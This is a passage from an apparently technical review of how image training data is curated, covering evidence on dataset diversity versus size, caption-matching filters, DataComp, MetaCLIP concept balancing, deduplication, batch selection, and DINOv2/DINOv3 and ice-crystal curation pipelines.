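The average rises from 37% to about 45%. (The paper's table lists 46%, but its text reports a gain of 7 points.) Each network made only about 50 attempts, and the averages for similar networks in the paper have standard errors of about 7 points, so a difference of 8 points could easily be due to chance. Dasari and colleagues describe the result as encouraging but not definitive.

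They argue the opposite of Cole and colleagues: a more varied dataset makes the training task harder, because the network has to compress a wider range of images, and this produces better features. Both explanations could be right, since the training methods differ. A contrastive network has to tell the images in a batch apart, which is easier when they vary. A masked autoencoder reconstructs each image separately, so the other images in the batch cannot make its task easier.

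Dasari and colleagues also compared five sources, using a million images from each. ImageNet and two collections of YouTube clips, one of human actions and one of hands handling objects, gave average success rates of 38% to 44%. First-person videos of daily life gave 28%, and videos of robots handling objects in a few laboratories gave 30%, although both seem closer to the robot's task. The same three sources did better with SimCLR and a smaller network, which makes the result more credible. With SimCLR, the varied ImageNet photographs gave 32% and the uniform robot videos 21%. If easy matching were the main problem, one would expect the robot videos to do better.

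An equal mixture of all five sources matched ImageNet's 41% success rate. Doubling the mixture to 2 million images in the same proportions left the rate at 41%, while adding a million images of hands to the smaller mixture instead raised it to 60%. The set with added hand images was less balanced than the equal mixture of the same size, because three fifths of its images came from one source. The gain is probably due to more relevant images, though some of it may be luck, since this was the best of five such additions.

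In *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained models on mixed image sources and tested them on 17 tasks, including walking, navigation and handling objects. They built four training sets from ImageNet and first-person videos from seven sources, the largest with 5.6 million images. Larger and more varied sets worked better on average but not on every task. For picking up objects with a mobile robot, the best training set contained only videos of people handling things, perhaps because the task involved little movement around the room. Size and diversity increased together, so the average gain could have come from either.

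### Hours of video with and without new scenes

*Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest separation of dataset size and diversity for robots. The team pre-trained a model to predict the next frames of a first-person video and the person's hand movements. They then adapted it to a simulated two-armed robot using 50 demonstrations of each of 50 tasks.

One experiment used two series of training sets, with 100, 500 and 1,000 hours of video drawn from a 5,000-hour collection. In one series, the number of tasks and scenes grew with the hours. In the other, every set covered all the tasks and scenes in the full collection, so more hours only added recordings of each.

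| Hours | Tasks, growing series | Scenes, growing series | Tasks, constant series | Scenes, constant series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 222 | 2,288 | 2,953 |
| 500 | 309 | 961 | 2,288 | 2,953 |
| 1,000 | 547 | 1,442 | 2,288 | 2,953 |
| 5,000 | 2,288 | 2,953 | 2,288 | 2,953 |

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of hours, and faster in the series with growing diversity. For each tenfold increase in hours, the additional gain was 2.0 points in the scenes used for the demonstrations, 4.7 points with unfamiliar backgrounds, and 4.5 points when the lighting, clutter and table height also changed. Ma and colleagues conclude that collectors should increase diversity and duration together.

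Both series end with the same 5,000 hours, so the steeper line must start lower. If the two fitted lines meet at 5,000 hours, the difference in slope implies that at 100 hours the varied set was ahead by about 3 points in familiar scenes and 8 points in each of the unfamiliar settings. In the main scaling experiment, gaining 8 points with unfamiliar backgrounds took about three times as many hours. Someone who can record only 100 hours should therefore spread them across thousands of tasks from the start, even though this leaves less than three minutes for each.

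These tests all took place in simulation. Dasari and colleagues found that simulated success explained only 32% of the variation in real success across their networks, and that simulation favoured the first-person videos that did worst on the real robot. The advantage of varied video may therefore be larger or smaller on a real robot.

### Training on a single image

The extreme case is a training set of one picture. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2020), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision, or what we can learn from a single image*, cut a large photograph into many crops and heavily rotated, scaled and recoloured them. Self-supervised training on these crops taught the first few layers of a network about as well as training on millions of images. These layers detect edges, colours and simple textures, which a single detailed photograph contains plenty of. The deeper layers, which respond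 to more complex patterns, did worse.

This result suggests that artificial alterations can replace varied photographs for the layers of a network that learn edges, but not for those that learn to recognize objects, since cropping a street scene can't produce a picture of a bird. Counting original images also understates how much variety a network receives during training.

### Why some results are positive and others negative

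Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how closely the training images match the test images. Varied data did worst in Cole and colleagues' mixing experiment. The uniform training set there came from the same source as the test images, so every image from elsewhere replaced a relevant one. Varied data did better when no training set closely matched the test, as when a network trained on ImageNet had to recognise scenes or a model trained on human video had to control a robot. In such cases, a broader set is more likely to include something useful.

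The gain from adding variety also depends on the starting level. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the benefit of more categories comes from the term $B/\sqrt{K}$, which falls quickly at first and then levels off. Going from 10 to 20 categories lowers it about seven times as much as going from 500 to 1,000. Ma and colleagues' narrowest set had only 62 tasks, and its varied counterpart had 37 times as many. Dasari and colleagues only doubled the number of categories from an already broad 500, so one would expect a small and uncertain gain.

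Measuring the effect of variety alone would require training sets that are equally relevant to the test but differ in how similar their images are to one another. Ma and colleagues came closest, because both of their series drew on the same collection of human video and neither contained any robots.

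## Filtering experiments on web image-text data

Most of the controlled experiments used no more than a few million images, often from collections that people had already cleaned. Web image-text pairs are far more numerous and much messier, so choosing them well can improve the quality of the training data as well as its diversity. Most filtering methods also change how closely the training data resembles the test data.

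### The DataComp benchmark

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built *DataComp*, a benchmark in which only the training data varies. They extracted about 88 billion image URLs with captions from Common Crawl, tried to download about 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. After removing unsafe material and near copies of test images, they kept a random 12.8 billion image-text pairs as a shared pool. Participants choose a subset of this pool, and a fixed program trains a CLIP model on it and measures the model's zero-shot performance on 38 tests.

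The benchmark fixes the size of the pool rather than the subset because a developer can keep any number of pairs up to the pool's size. It also sets the number of pairs seen in training equal to the pool size, so a model trained on a quarter of the pool makes four passes through that subset. A strict filter can lose its advantage when training runs much longer.

There are four scales. At the smallest, the pool and the training budget are both 12.8 million pairs, and training takes 4 GPU hours. Each larger scale multiplies both by ten, and the two largest also use bigger networks. A run at the largest scale, with 12.8 billion pairs, takes about 41,000 GPU hours. Filters rank in broadly the same order at every scale, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90, so researchers can try out ideas with little compute.

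### Matching captions to images

The most common filter scores how well each caption fits its image. An existing CLIP model turns the image into a list of numbers $v$ and the caption into a list $t$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}.$$

The curator keeps every pair scoring above a threshold, which was 0.28 for LAION's English pairs. Gadre and colleagues kept the best-scoring 30% of their pool. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of which people and websites this filter excludes, repeats the filtering on Gadre and colleagues' smallest pool, where a threshold of 0.243 leaves 3.84 million pairs.

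Caption matching raises quality but does not improve diversity, because it judges each pair separately, and a thousand copies of one well-captioned photograph would all pass. In *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025) instead used CLIP's similarities to estimate how much each image narrows or shifts the range of likely captions. Selecting pairs by this measure worked about as well as LAION's filter.

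Gadre and colleagues compared caption matching with simpler rules and with filters that select images similar to those in ImageNet. The table gives results, in percent, for a pool of 1.28 billion image-text pairs.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 billion | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
| Basic rules (English, caption length, image size) | 298 million | 51.6 | 48.0 | 45.8 |
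| Caption names an ImageNet category | 317 million | 56.1 | 35.2 | 46.6 |
| Image resembles ImageNet images | 293 million | 57.2 | 47.9 | 47.6 |
| Caption matches image | 384 million | 57.8 | 46.6 | 52.9 |
| Resembles ImageNet and caption matches | 140 million | 63.1 | 49.8 | 53.7 |

The team grouped the pool's images into 100,000 clusters and kept the clusters nearest to ImageNet's training images. This filter and caption matching gave almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but caption matching was 5 points better across all the tests. Much of the cluster filter's benefit is therefore specific to ImageNet. Random subsets never beat the whole pool, so the gains come from which pairs the filters keep, not from training repeatedly on a smaller set.

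At the full scale, the combined filter kept 1.4 billion pairs, a dataset called DataComp-1B. A model trained on it reached 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 72.3% for one trained on the unfiltered pool. OpenAI's original CLIP model, with the same architecture and training compute, scored 75.5%. DataComp-1B is three and a half times as large as OpenAI's dataset, but Gadre and colleagues also found a subset of 400 million pairs that beat OpenAI's.

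ImageNet is a favourable test for DataComp-1B, whose filter used ImageNet's own images. But DataComp-1B's advantage over OpenAI's data is no smaller on the other tests. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) reports an average over all 38 tests of 66.3% for DataComp-1B and 61.7% for OpenAI's data. The unfiltered pool of 12.8 billion pairs averages 62.1%, about the same as OpenAI's 400 million selected pairs at the same training budget.

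With the smallest pool, strict filtering did worse than looser filtering. The combined filter left 1.4 million pairs and led to 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet, while caption matching alone left 3.8 million and led to 5.1%. Training repeats each of the combined filter's pairs about nine times at every scale, so repetition alone can't explain why this filter beats caption matching with large pools but not with small ones. The 1.4 million different pairs were probably too few. Sorscher and colleagues had also found that strict selection works better with larger pools.

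### Training a network to filter

Fang and colleagues found no correlation between how well a CLIP model performs and how well it filters training data. One model with ImageNet accuracy 30% below that of OpenAI's CLIP filtered data just as well.

A filter's usefulness depended on how clean its own training data was. The team trained filters on 10 million pairs from CC12M, a fairly clean set of captioned web images, and then replaced more and more of them with unfiltered pairs. The filters' accuracy as classifiers fell gradually, but their usefulness as filters dropped as soon as a small share of the data was unfiltered. The datasets they chose were then only slightly better than unfiltered data. A plausible reason is that a network trained on mismatched pairs learns to give such pairs high scores.

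A CLIP-type network was also the best filter. At the 128 million scale, filtering with a CLIP network trained on CC12M raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 28.9%. Filtering with classifiers that used only the image to predict whether it could have come from CC12M gave at most 21.8%.

Fang and colleagues built their best filter by training OpenAI's CLIP further on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then fine-tuning it on ImageNet and two captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr30k. Keeping the best-scoring 15% of the DataComp pool gave a dataset of about 2 billion pairs, DFN-2B. At the full scale, training on DFN-2B instead of DataComp-1B raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4%, but raised the average over 38 tests only from 66.3% to 66.9%.

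The fine-tuning helps explain this difference. At the 1.28 billion scale, it raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.4 points and the overall average by 1.0. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a reproduction with public data, where fine-tuning the filter added 4.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on average. A filter network therefore raises quality, and fine-tuning it also steers the selection towards particular tests, but neither step is designed to increase diversity.

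The verified pairs were more useful for training the filter than for training the final model. Adding all 357 million pairs to DFN-2B changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points. Adding them to data chosen by OpenAI's CLIP gave 77.4% accuracy, compared with 81.4% from DFN-2B alone.

The 81.4% model outscored a much bigger network trained on LAION's 2.3 billion pairs, which reached 80.1% with about 16 times as much computation. The true multiple is somewhat lower, because this estimate leaves out a shortcut that reduced the computation needed to train the bigger network. The two were nearly equal on the average of 38 tests, at 66.9% and 66.7%.

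### Balancing by concept

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, tried to reconstruct how OpenAI had chosen its 400 million pairs. Their method, MetaCLIP, uses no neural network to judge the pairs. It works in three steps:

1. Compile a list of 500,000 entries from the dictionary database WordNet and from Wikipedia's words, phrases and article titles.
2. Search each caption for these entries and discard pairs that match none. About half of the English pairs survive.
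3. Count the matches $n_e$ for each entry $e$ and select pairs so that no entry contributes more than about $\tau = 20{,}000$.

In the third step, each matching entry gives the pair a separate chance of $\min(1, \tau/n_e)$ to be kept. The chance that at least one of them keeps it is

$$p = 1 - \prod_e \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{n_e}\right)\right).$$

The entry "photo" had 54 million matches, so a caption that matches only that entry has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being kept. A caption that also names a rare fish with fewer than 20,000 matches is always kept. Only 16,000 of the 500,000 entries exceeded the 20,000-match limit, but they accounted for 94.5% of all matches. Another 114,000 entries had no matches.

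Xu and colleagues trained the same small network on several datasets, each time with a budget of 12.8 billion pairs.

| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pairs in any language | 1.1 billion | 54.1 |
| English web pairs | 400 million | 57.4 |
| Pairs that match an entry | 400 million | 60.8 |
| All pairs that match an entry | 1.6 billion | 61.9 |
| Balanced selection from those 1.6 billion | 400 million | 65.5 |
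| OpenAI's dataset | 400 million | 63.4 |

This is some of the best evidence that a better-selected dataset can beat a larger one. Quadrupling the number of matched pairs added 1.1 points, while balancing them at a constant size added 4.7. The balanced set also averaged 58.2% across 26 tests, compared with 56.6% for the full 1.6 billion pairs.

The balanced set is a subset of the 1.6 billion pairs, so its advantage over them comes from how training divides a fixed budget, not from new variety. Rare concepts take up a larger share of the smaller set, and the model trains on each of their pairs about four times as often. Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 63.4% on bird species and from 19.9% to 26.8% on aircraft, but fell from 77.0% to 70.7% on cars. Balancing mainly raises diversity, though it may also raise quality because captions that match many entries are more likely to stay.

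A larger pool helped when it supplied more rare concepts. Xu and colleagues applied the same limit to 10.7 billion matched pairs to get a balanced set of 1 billion. With a larger network and the same training budget, ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% to 79.0%. Raising the limit to 170,000 added 1.5 billion pairs, all for concepts that already had 20,000. Accuracy then rose only to 79.2%, and the average of 26 tests fell from 70.2% to 69.8%.

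On DataComp's pool, balancing worked less well than filtering. A balanced set of 1 billion pairs reached 76.7% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for DataComp-1B with the same architecture and budget. Some of this gap must come from the fact that DataComp's filter used ImageNet images, and the training settings also differed. *MicroCLIP* (2026) applies balancing to microscope images, with a limit of 5,000 for each combination of cell structure and cell line.

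### Removing near-duplicates

Web collections contain many copies that differ slightly in size, cropping or colour, which a search for identical files misses. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) finds these copies by comparing the features that a pre-trained network produces for images. It first sorts the images into 50,000 clusters by these features. Within each cluster, it treats every pair of images whose cosine similarity is above a threshold as duplicates, and keeps one image from each group of duplicates. Comparing images only within clusters takes about 50,000 times fewer comparisons than comparing every pair in the collection.

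They applied the method to LAION-440M, a caption-filtered subset of LAION. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "image not found" icon. Removing only practically identical images cut the collection by a fifth. Removing half required a looser threshold of about 0.88, which also counts different photographs of similar things as duplicates.

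Abbas and colleagues trained each model for 32 passes through its data, so a smaller dataset also meant less training. With half the pairs and half the training steps, ImageNet accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 68.7% for the full dataset. The average of 24 other tests rose slightly, from 54.1% to 54.6%. With half the pairs and three quarters of the steps, both results were better than with the full dataset, at 69.2% and 55.1%. Removing pairs at random lowered accuracy much more.

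The method removes duplicates without using the captions, so it raises diversity but does not change quality. The results were almost the same whichever copy it kept. They support the claim about less computation more strongly than DataComp's results do, because every DataComp model trains for the same number of steps. Developers now use the same approach for video. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports that deduplication removed about 30% of the training clips for *Cosmos*.

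### Choosing batches during training

Unlike the methods described so far, JEST, from *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (2024), chooses data during training rather than beforehand. It draws a batch two, five or ten times larger than needed and trains only on the part with the highest *learnability*. A pair is learnable if the model in training still gets it wrong but a reference model, trained beforehand, gets it right. This avoids both pairs that the model has already learned and pairs whose text doesn't match the image.

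JEST selects image-text pairs jointly because the difficulty of a pair depends on the rest of the batch. When it discarded 50%, 80% and 90% of each large batch, JEST matched the score of a model trained on 3 billion randomly chosen examples after training on 2 billion, 1 billion and 0.67 billion examples, respectively. Scoring pairs individually did much worse, and at high discard rates it did worse than no selection.

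The method raises quality, meaning how useful the data is to the model at that point in training, but does not aim at diversity. A batch of confusable pairs may well be less varied than a random one, which would fit Cole and colleagues' suggestion that varied batches can make contrastive training too easy.

### Self-filtering and automated curation

Most of these filters depend on a model that someone else has already trained. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, tested whether a CLIP model can filter its own training data from the start. The model trains on the whole pool for a while, scores every pair by how well the caption and image match, and marks the best 30% or 40%. Training then continues on the full pool with the marked pairs twice as likely to appear, and the process repeats.

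If the model marks 30% of the pairs, those pairs make up about 46% of the next training round. The rest of the pool stays available, so the model can still learn from difficult pairs that it first mistook for noise. The method therefore raises quality while preserving diversity, much like Ayed and Hayou's proposal to mix in random examples from the rejected data.

On DataComp's smallest pool, with a training budget eight times the usual size, self-filtering beat both training on all the data and training on pairs chosen by OpenAI's CLIP, even though every example used to train its filter counted toward the budget. The comparison with OpenAI's filter may overstate the advantage of self-filtering, because longer training repeats that filter's small, fixed selection many times. If that filter kept the usual 30% of pairs, the model would have trained on each one about 30 times.

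In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents search for a good filter. An agent inspects the pool, writes a program to select data, receives test scores for a model trained on the selection, and tries again. On DataComp's smallest pool, Anthropic's Claude Code clearly beat filtering by caption match after ten attempts per session.

Part of that gain may come from fitting the tests, because the agent received scores from the same tests that determined its result, and the benchmark counts its best attempt. Kang and colleagues partly checked for this in their main experiment, on fine-tuning a model that answers questions about images. Claude Code averaged 33.7 there, compared with 32.5 for the best of ten random selections, so having several attempts would not by itself explain its lead. In one session that the team analysed, only two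 of the ten attempts used a new kind of method, and the others mostly adjusted the proportions of different sources.

### Production pipelines

Companies now combine several of these methods. For *Xray-Visual Models*, Meta started with more than 100 billion images and videos from Facebook and Instagram. It balanced the image captions by concept, repeating rare words and thinning out common ones, which raised the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier from 65.4% to 72.7%. Meta then removed poorly matched pairs with a MetaCLIP model and softened the training targets to allow for remaining errors. Together, these two steps raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% in a shorter test.

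Balancing added 7.3 points and filtering added at most 1.1, which suggests that the uneven distribution of concepts was the larger problem in this collection. However, the comparison favours balancing, because the filtering test started from already balanced data, which left less room for improvement.

*TuringViT* (2026), from the carmaker XPeng, describes a pipeline that discards blurred or very small images, has several models write new captions for each remaining image, and keeps the caption that best distinguishes the image from others and contains the most information. The resulting model beat Google's SigLIP2 with a tenth as much data.

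This is weak evidence about curation because the XPeng team also changed the network's architecture. The count of training images does not include the data used to train the captioning models. Such a pipeline mainly raises quality, and it can do so without discarding images.

### Models that answer questions about images

*20/20 Vision Language Models*, published in May 2026, isolates the effect of the data much better. Its authors work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation, so they have a commercial interest in finding a large effect. They started with about 10 million examples from MAmmoTH-VL, a public collection of images with questions and answers. They trained one group of models on the original collection and another on a curated version. Each model trained on 25 billion *tokens*, the small units into which such models divide text and images.

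To make the curated version, the team removed duplicates, filtered out poor examples, changed the mixture of sources, and added synthetic examples, some of them written for particular skills. Because curation here included making new data, the overall gain isn't a measure of what selecting better examples would achieve alone.

Average accuracy on 20 public tests rose by 13.0 points for models with 1 billion parameters, 11.7 points at 2 billion and 14.0 points at 4 billion. The gain shows no downward trend with model size over this range.

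For the 2-billion-parameter models, the team separated 11 tests whose formats had influenced the curation from 9 whose formats had not. The average score rose from 55.1% to 70.5% on the 11 and from 52.2% to 59.4% on the 9. All 9 improved, including a test that requires comparing several images, although the models had trained only on single images.

Four tests that ask the model to locate objects in a picture account for nearly three fifths of the total improvement across the 20 tests. Their average score rose by about 34 points, and without them the average gain is about 6 points. The gain was 4.8 points on the other seven tests that had influenced the curation and 7.2 on the unseen tests, so the improvement is not just a result of preparing for the tests. However, 6 or 7 points is a better guide than 12 to what a new task might gain.

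### What filtering costs

Training on an image-text pair means running it through the network and then calculating how each parameter should change. The second step takes about twice as much computation as the first. Scoring a pair requires only the first step, so it takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it with a network of the same size.

Some filters require a lot of computation. DataComp's best filter scored all 12.8 billion pairs with a network as large as the final model, which also trained on 12.8 billion examples, so scoring took about a third as much computation as training. At the two smaller scales, the scoring network needs nearly 12 times as much computation per pair as the small network that participants train, so scoring the pool takes about four times as much computation as training the model. The benchmark's fixed training budget doesn't count any of the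 computation used for scoring.

Smaller filters take much less computation. Scoring the full pool with a network the size of Fang and colleagues' filter would take about 3% of the computation used to train the final model, and they say training the filter takes less than 2%. Abbas and colleagues spent about 110 GPU hours removing duplicates, roughly 1% of the 11,541 they spent training on the full dataset. That share is low partly because training made 32 passes through the data, and it would be 29% for a single pass.

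JEST scores many pairs that it never trains on. When it discards 90% of each batch, it must score 6.7 billion examples to train on 0.67 billion. If the full network scores each example once, the total computation equals that of training on about 2.9 billion examples, almost the same as the 3 billion that it replaces, and the reference model adds more. JEST can therefore save substantial computation only if scoring takes less computation than this, for example because it uses smaller images.

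Training the filter also takes computation. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million pairs, and training it took as much computation as training the DataComp model it helped to improve, so counting it in full would double the computation for a single run. The filter doesn't have to be such a large model, and MetaCLIP selects data without any model. Fang and colleagues trained a filter from scratch on about 30 million public pairs. At the 1.28 billion scale, a model trained on the data it selected reached 59.1% on ImageNet, compared with 57.8% when OpenAI's CLIP was the filter.

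The computation needed to select data matters much less when many training runs share one selection. Gadre and colleagues published their scores with the pool, so its users don't have to recalculate them, and Abbas and colleagues suggest removing duplicates once and distributing the result. Different models can also use the same selection. DataComp-1B remained better than OpenAI's and LAION's data for two smaller networks, and XPeng's developers took many of their images from DataComp-1B and LAION.

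A selection cannot be shared when it depends on the model being trained, so JEST and self-filtering have to score the data again in every run. A published selection may also suit some purposes and not others. Meta's developers found that MetaCLIP's data helped their models write captions but made them worse at retrieving images from the company's own collections.

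## Image-only models trained on curated collections

Self-supervised models learn from images alone, so their developers have no captions to compare with the pictures or to search for rare concepts. Instead, they curate with *embeddings*, the features that an already trained network computes for each image. Similar images usually have similar embeddings, so a program can find copies, look up the web images closest to a chosen photograph, or sort billions of images into groups.

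The simplest alternative to curation is to rely on dataset size. In 2021, Goyal and colleagues trained a model called SEER on a billion uncurated images. A successor with 10 billion parameters reached 79.8% on ImageNet with a linear classifier, according to Oquab and colleagues. A network with about 300 million parameters, trained by a different self-supervised method on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, reached 82.1%. This comparison exaggerates the weakness of uncurated data, because the smaller network was trained on the same kind of images used in the test. Still, researchers usually had to fine-tune models like SEER to get good results, and DINOv2 was designed to produce features that work without fine-tuning.

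### Retrieving images that resemble chosen ones

Oquab and colleagues built DINOv2's training set around *seed datasets*, existing collections that people had already selected, such as ImageNet and smaller sets of flowers, cars and landmarks. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Remove near-copies from the web images. A program links each image to those of its 64 nearest neighbours that have a cosine similarity above 0.6, and keeps one image from each linked group. This reduced 1.3 billion images to 1.1 billion.
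2. Remove images that closely resemble those in the benchmarks, which left 744 million.
3. Retrieve web images that resemble the seeds. For each photograph in the full ImageNet (14 million images in about 22,000 categories), the program takes the four closest web images. For each one in the 1,000-category subset, it takes 32. For small seed datasets, it sorts the web images into 100,000 clusters, samples from every cluster that matches more than three seed images, and stops at a million images per dataset.
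4. Add some of the seed datasets themselves, including the full ImageNet.

A set of 1,020 flower photographs was used to retrieve a million web images. But the full ImageNet and the web images retrieved for it and its subset make up 112 million of the dataset's 142 million images, or 79%.

The number of different images is probably somewhat lower than 142 million. The same image can be retrieved more than once, because two seeds can share a neighbour and the subset's photographs also belong to the full ImageNet. The retrieved totals are exactly 4 and 32 times the numbers of ImageNet seeds, which suggests that they include these repeats.

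Removing copies raises diversity, while retrieval mainly makes the collection more relevant to the seeds. *Automated data curation for self-supervised learning in underwater acoustic analysis* (2025) objects that the method still needs a large labelled dataset for matching. The method never uses the labels, but the people who assembled the seed datasets largely determined what the final collection covers.

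Oquab and colleagues estimate that the whole project took around 200,000 GPU days. The selection took no more than 7,700 GPU hours, less than 0.2% of that total.

### Curated, random and hand-picked images

To test the curated collection, the team trained the same 1.1-billion-parameter network on each of three datasets for the same number of steps: the full ImageNet, a random sample of 142 million web images, and the curated collection. The table gives scores for the frozen networks. The landmark test is to find other photographs of the same Oxford building, and segmentation means naming the object or surface at every point in a picture.

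| Test | Full ImageNet, 14 million | Random web images, 142 million | Curated images, 142 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 85.9 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Plant and animal species (iNaturalist 2021) | 85.6 | 76.4 | 86.4 |
| Scenes (Places205) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| Landmarks (Oxford) | 62.5 | 54.3 | 64.6 |
| Segmentation (ADE20K) | 46.6 | 48.5 | 47.7 |

At equal size, the curated images beat the random ones by about 10 points on species and landmarks and by 2.5 on ImageNet. Curation made almost no difference on scenes and gave slightly worse results on segmentation, even though ADE20K was one of the seed datasets. Web photographs often show whole rooms and streets, whereas most ImageNet pictures centre on one object, which may explain why random images did comparatively well on these two tests. Cole and colleagues also found that variety helped scene recognition but not species recognition.

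Oquab and colleagues point out that the curated set helped on the species and scene datasets, although neither served as a seed. The gain on species is not very surprising. Training on the full ImageNet alone gave a score of 85.6 there, so the seeds already covered plants and animals well.

The full ImageNet, with a tenth as many images, also came within 2.1 points of the curated collection on every test in the table. This supports the claim that fewer images can be enough, but it doesn't show that using fewer images saves computation, because all three training runs were equally long. The larger collection became more useful as the network grew, much as Zhai and colleagues had found with labelled photographs.

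### Balancing a collection without seeds

In *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) present a curation method that does not need seed datasets. They argue that a pre-training dataset should be large, diverse and balanced, whereas web collections are very unbalanced.

Suppose a pool contains three clusters, with 900 pictures of shoes, 90 of bicycles and 10 of lighthouses, and a curator wants 90 images. A random draw gives about 81 shoes, 8 bicycles and 1 lighthouse. A balanced draw sets a common limit $c$ and takes

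$$n_j = \min(s_j, c), \qquad \sum_j n_j = N,$$

where $s_j$ is the size of cluster $j$, $n_j$ the number of images taken from it and $N$ the total wanted. Here $c = 40$, so the draw contains 40 shoes, 40 bicycles and all 10 lighthouses. The curator keeps about one shoe picture in 22 and every lighthouse.

This works only if the clusters correspond to subjects, and ordinary clustering tends to split common subjects into many clusters. The usual algorithm, *k-means*, places cluster centres so that images lie close to their nearest centre, so most of the centres end up in crowded regions. If it divided the shoes into nine clusters of 100 and left the bicycles and lighthouses as one cluster each, drawing 90 images equally from the 11 clusters would give about 74 shoes, 8 bicycles and 8 lighthouses.

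Vo and colleagues therefore cluster the cluster centres, then cluster the centres of those clusters, and so on. In the example, a second level would group the nine shoe centres together. The curator then divides the sample from the top down, allotting 40 images to shoes and then four or five of those to each of the nine kinds of shoe.

A standard result about k-means shows why several levels of clustering help. With many clusters in $d$ dimensions, the density of the centres is proportional to $p^{d/(d+2)}$, where $p$ is the density of the images. If one region is 100 times as dense as another and $d = 20$, its centres are still about 66 times as dense. Each further level applies the exponent again, so after five levels the ratio is about 17. The method speeds this up by *resampling*, keeping an equal number of points near each centre and clustering again. For example, *MarineSet* (2026),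 a collection of underwater sound recordings, used four levels with 6,000, 400, 40 and 10 clusters and ten rounds of resampling.

Balancing makes rare images more common whether or not they are useful. If the ten lighthouse images were corrupted files, the balanced draw would still keep all of them. The method can also balance only the differences that the embedding network detects. In at least one test, hierarchical selection did no better than random selection.

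### Combining balance and retrieval

For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues selected training data from about 17 billion Instagram images. They chose one part by hierarchical clustering, with five levels that ran from 200 million clusters down to 25,000, and another by retrieving images similar to those in seed datasets. They also added public datasets such as ImageNet and a collection of street photographs.

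One in ten training batches consists entirely of images from ImageNet's 1,000-category subset, and the other batches mix the remaining sources. With 4,096 images per batch and a million steps, the model trains on each of these images about 320 times, and on the average image from the rest of the collection about twice.

The team compared four kinds of training data in runs of 200,000 steps. ObjectNet tests models on everyday objects, and the last column shows results for finding photographs of the same Paris landmark.

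| Training data | ImageNet, nearest neighbour | ImageNet, linear | ObjectNet | Species | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 80.1 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustered | 79.4 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieved | 84.0 | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Mixed | 84.6 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

The comparison of raw and clustered data is a good test of balance. At the main run's batch size, 200,000 steps process about 820 million images. The raw pool and the clustered set are both larger than that, so the two models could train on equal numbers of different images without repeating any. Clustering raised species accuracy by 11.2 points and the landmark score by 21.9. Clustering used no seed datasets, so a closer match to the benchmarks is unlikely to explain the gains, although the embeddings came from DINOv2, whose own training data was built around benchmarks.

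Retrieval did better than clustering on ImageNet and species, and clustering did better on ObjectNet and the Paris landmarks. The mixture scored highest on every test, but only 0.5 to 1.0 points above the better of the two methods. On ImageNet, some of that gain probably comes from the ImageNet batches.

### A smaller set of ice crystals

In specialised fields, a balanced subset could save researchers computation and labelling work. In *Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning*, Ko, Lindsten and colleagues (2025) used 3.2 million photographs of cloud particles from 13 research flight campaigns. The shapes of ice crystals affect how clouds reflect sunlight, but some shapes are far more common in the photographs than others. The team used a four-level version of Vo and colleagues' method to select 1.2 million images, then tested how well a small network could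 recognise crystal shapes.

| Crystal images | Starting weights | Passes | Total images processed | Nearest neighbour (%) | Linear classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ImageNet | 0 | 0 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| All 3.2 million | Random | 100 | 320 million | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| Balanced 1.2 million | Random | 100 | 120 million | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| Balanced 1.2 million | ImageNet | 10 | 12 million | 81.6 | 84.4 |

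Ko and colleagues report that the last model was the most accurate and took about 30 times less computation than training on all the images. Balancing accounts for only a factor of 2.7 of that reduction. The remaining factor of 10 comes from making fewer passes, which the team combined with starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. They did not train a network with the same starting weights for ten passes through all 3.2 million images, so it is unclear how much of the final accuracy came from balancing.

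The figure also excludes the computation needed to select the images. The embeddings for the clustering came from the network trained for 100 passes through the full collection, the long run that the short one is supposed to replace. Ko and colleagues suggest that embeddings from an existing ImageNet network might work too. If they do, anyone who can download such a network would get most of the saving in computation.

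The fairest comparison is between the two networks that started from random weights. The one trained on balanced data was 2.6 points more accurate with nearest neighbours and 2.2 points more accurate with a linear classifier, and it used less than half the images and computation. The test set had only 1,800 images, so each score has a standard error of about one point. Those images also included equal numbers of each shape, which favours balanced training data, so the gain might be smaller on a test with the natural mix of shapes.

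### Does retrieval favour the benchmarks?

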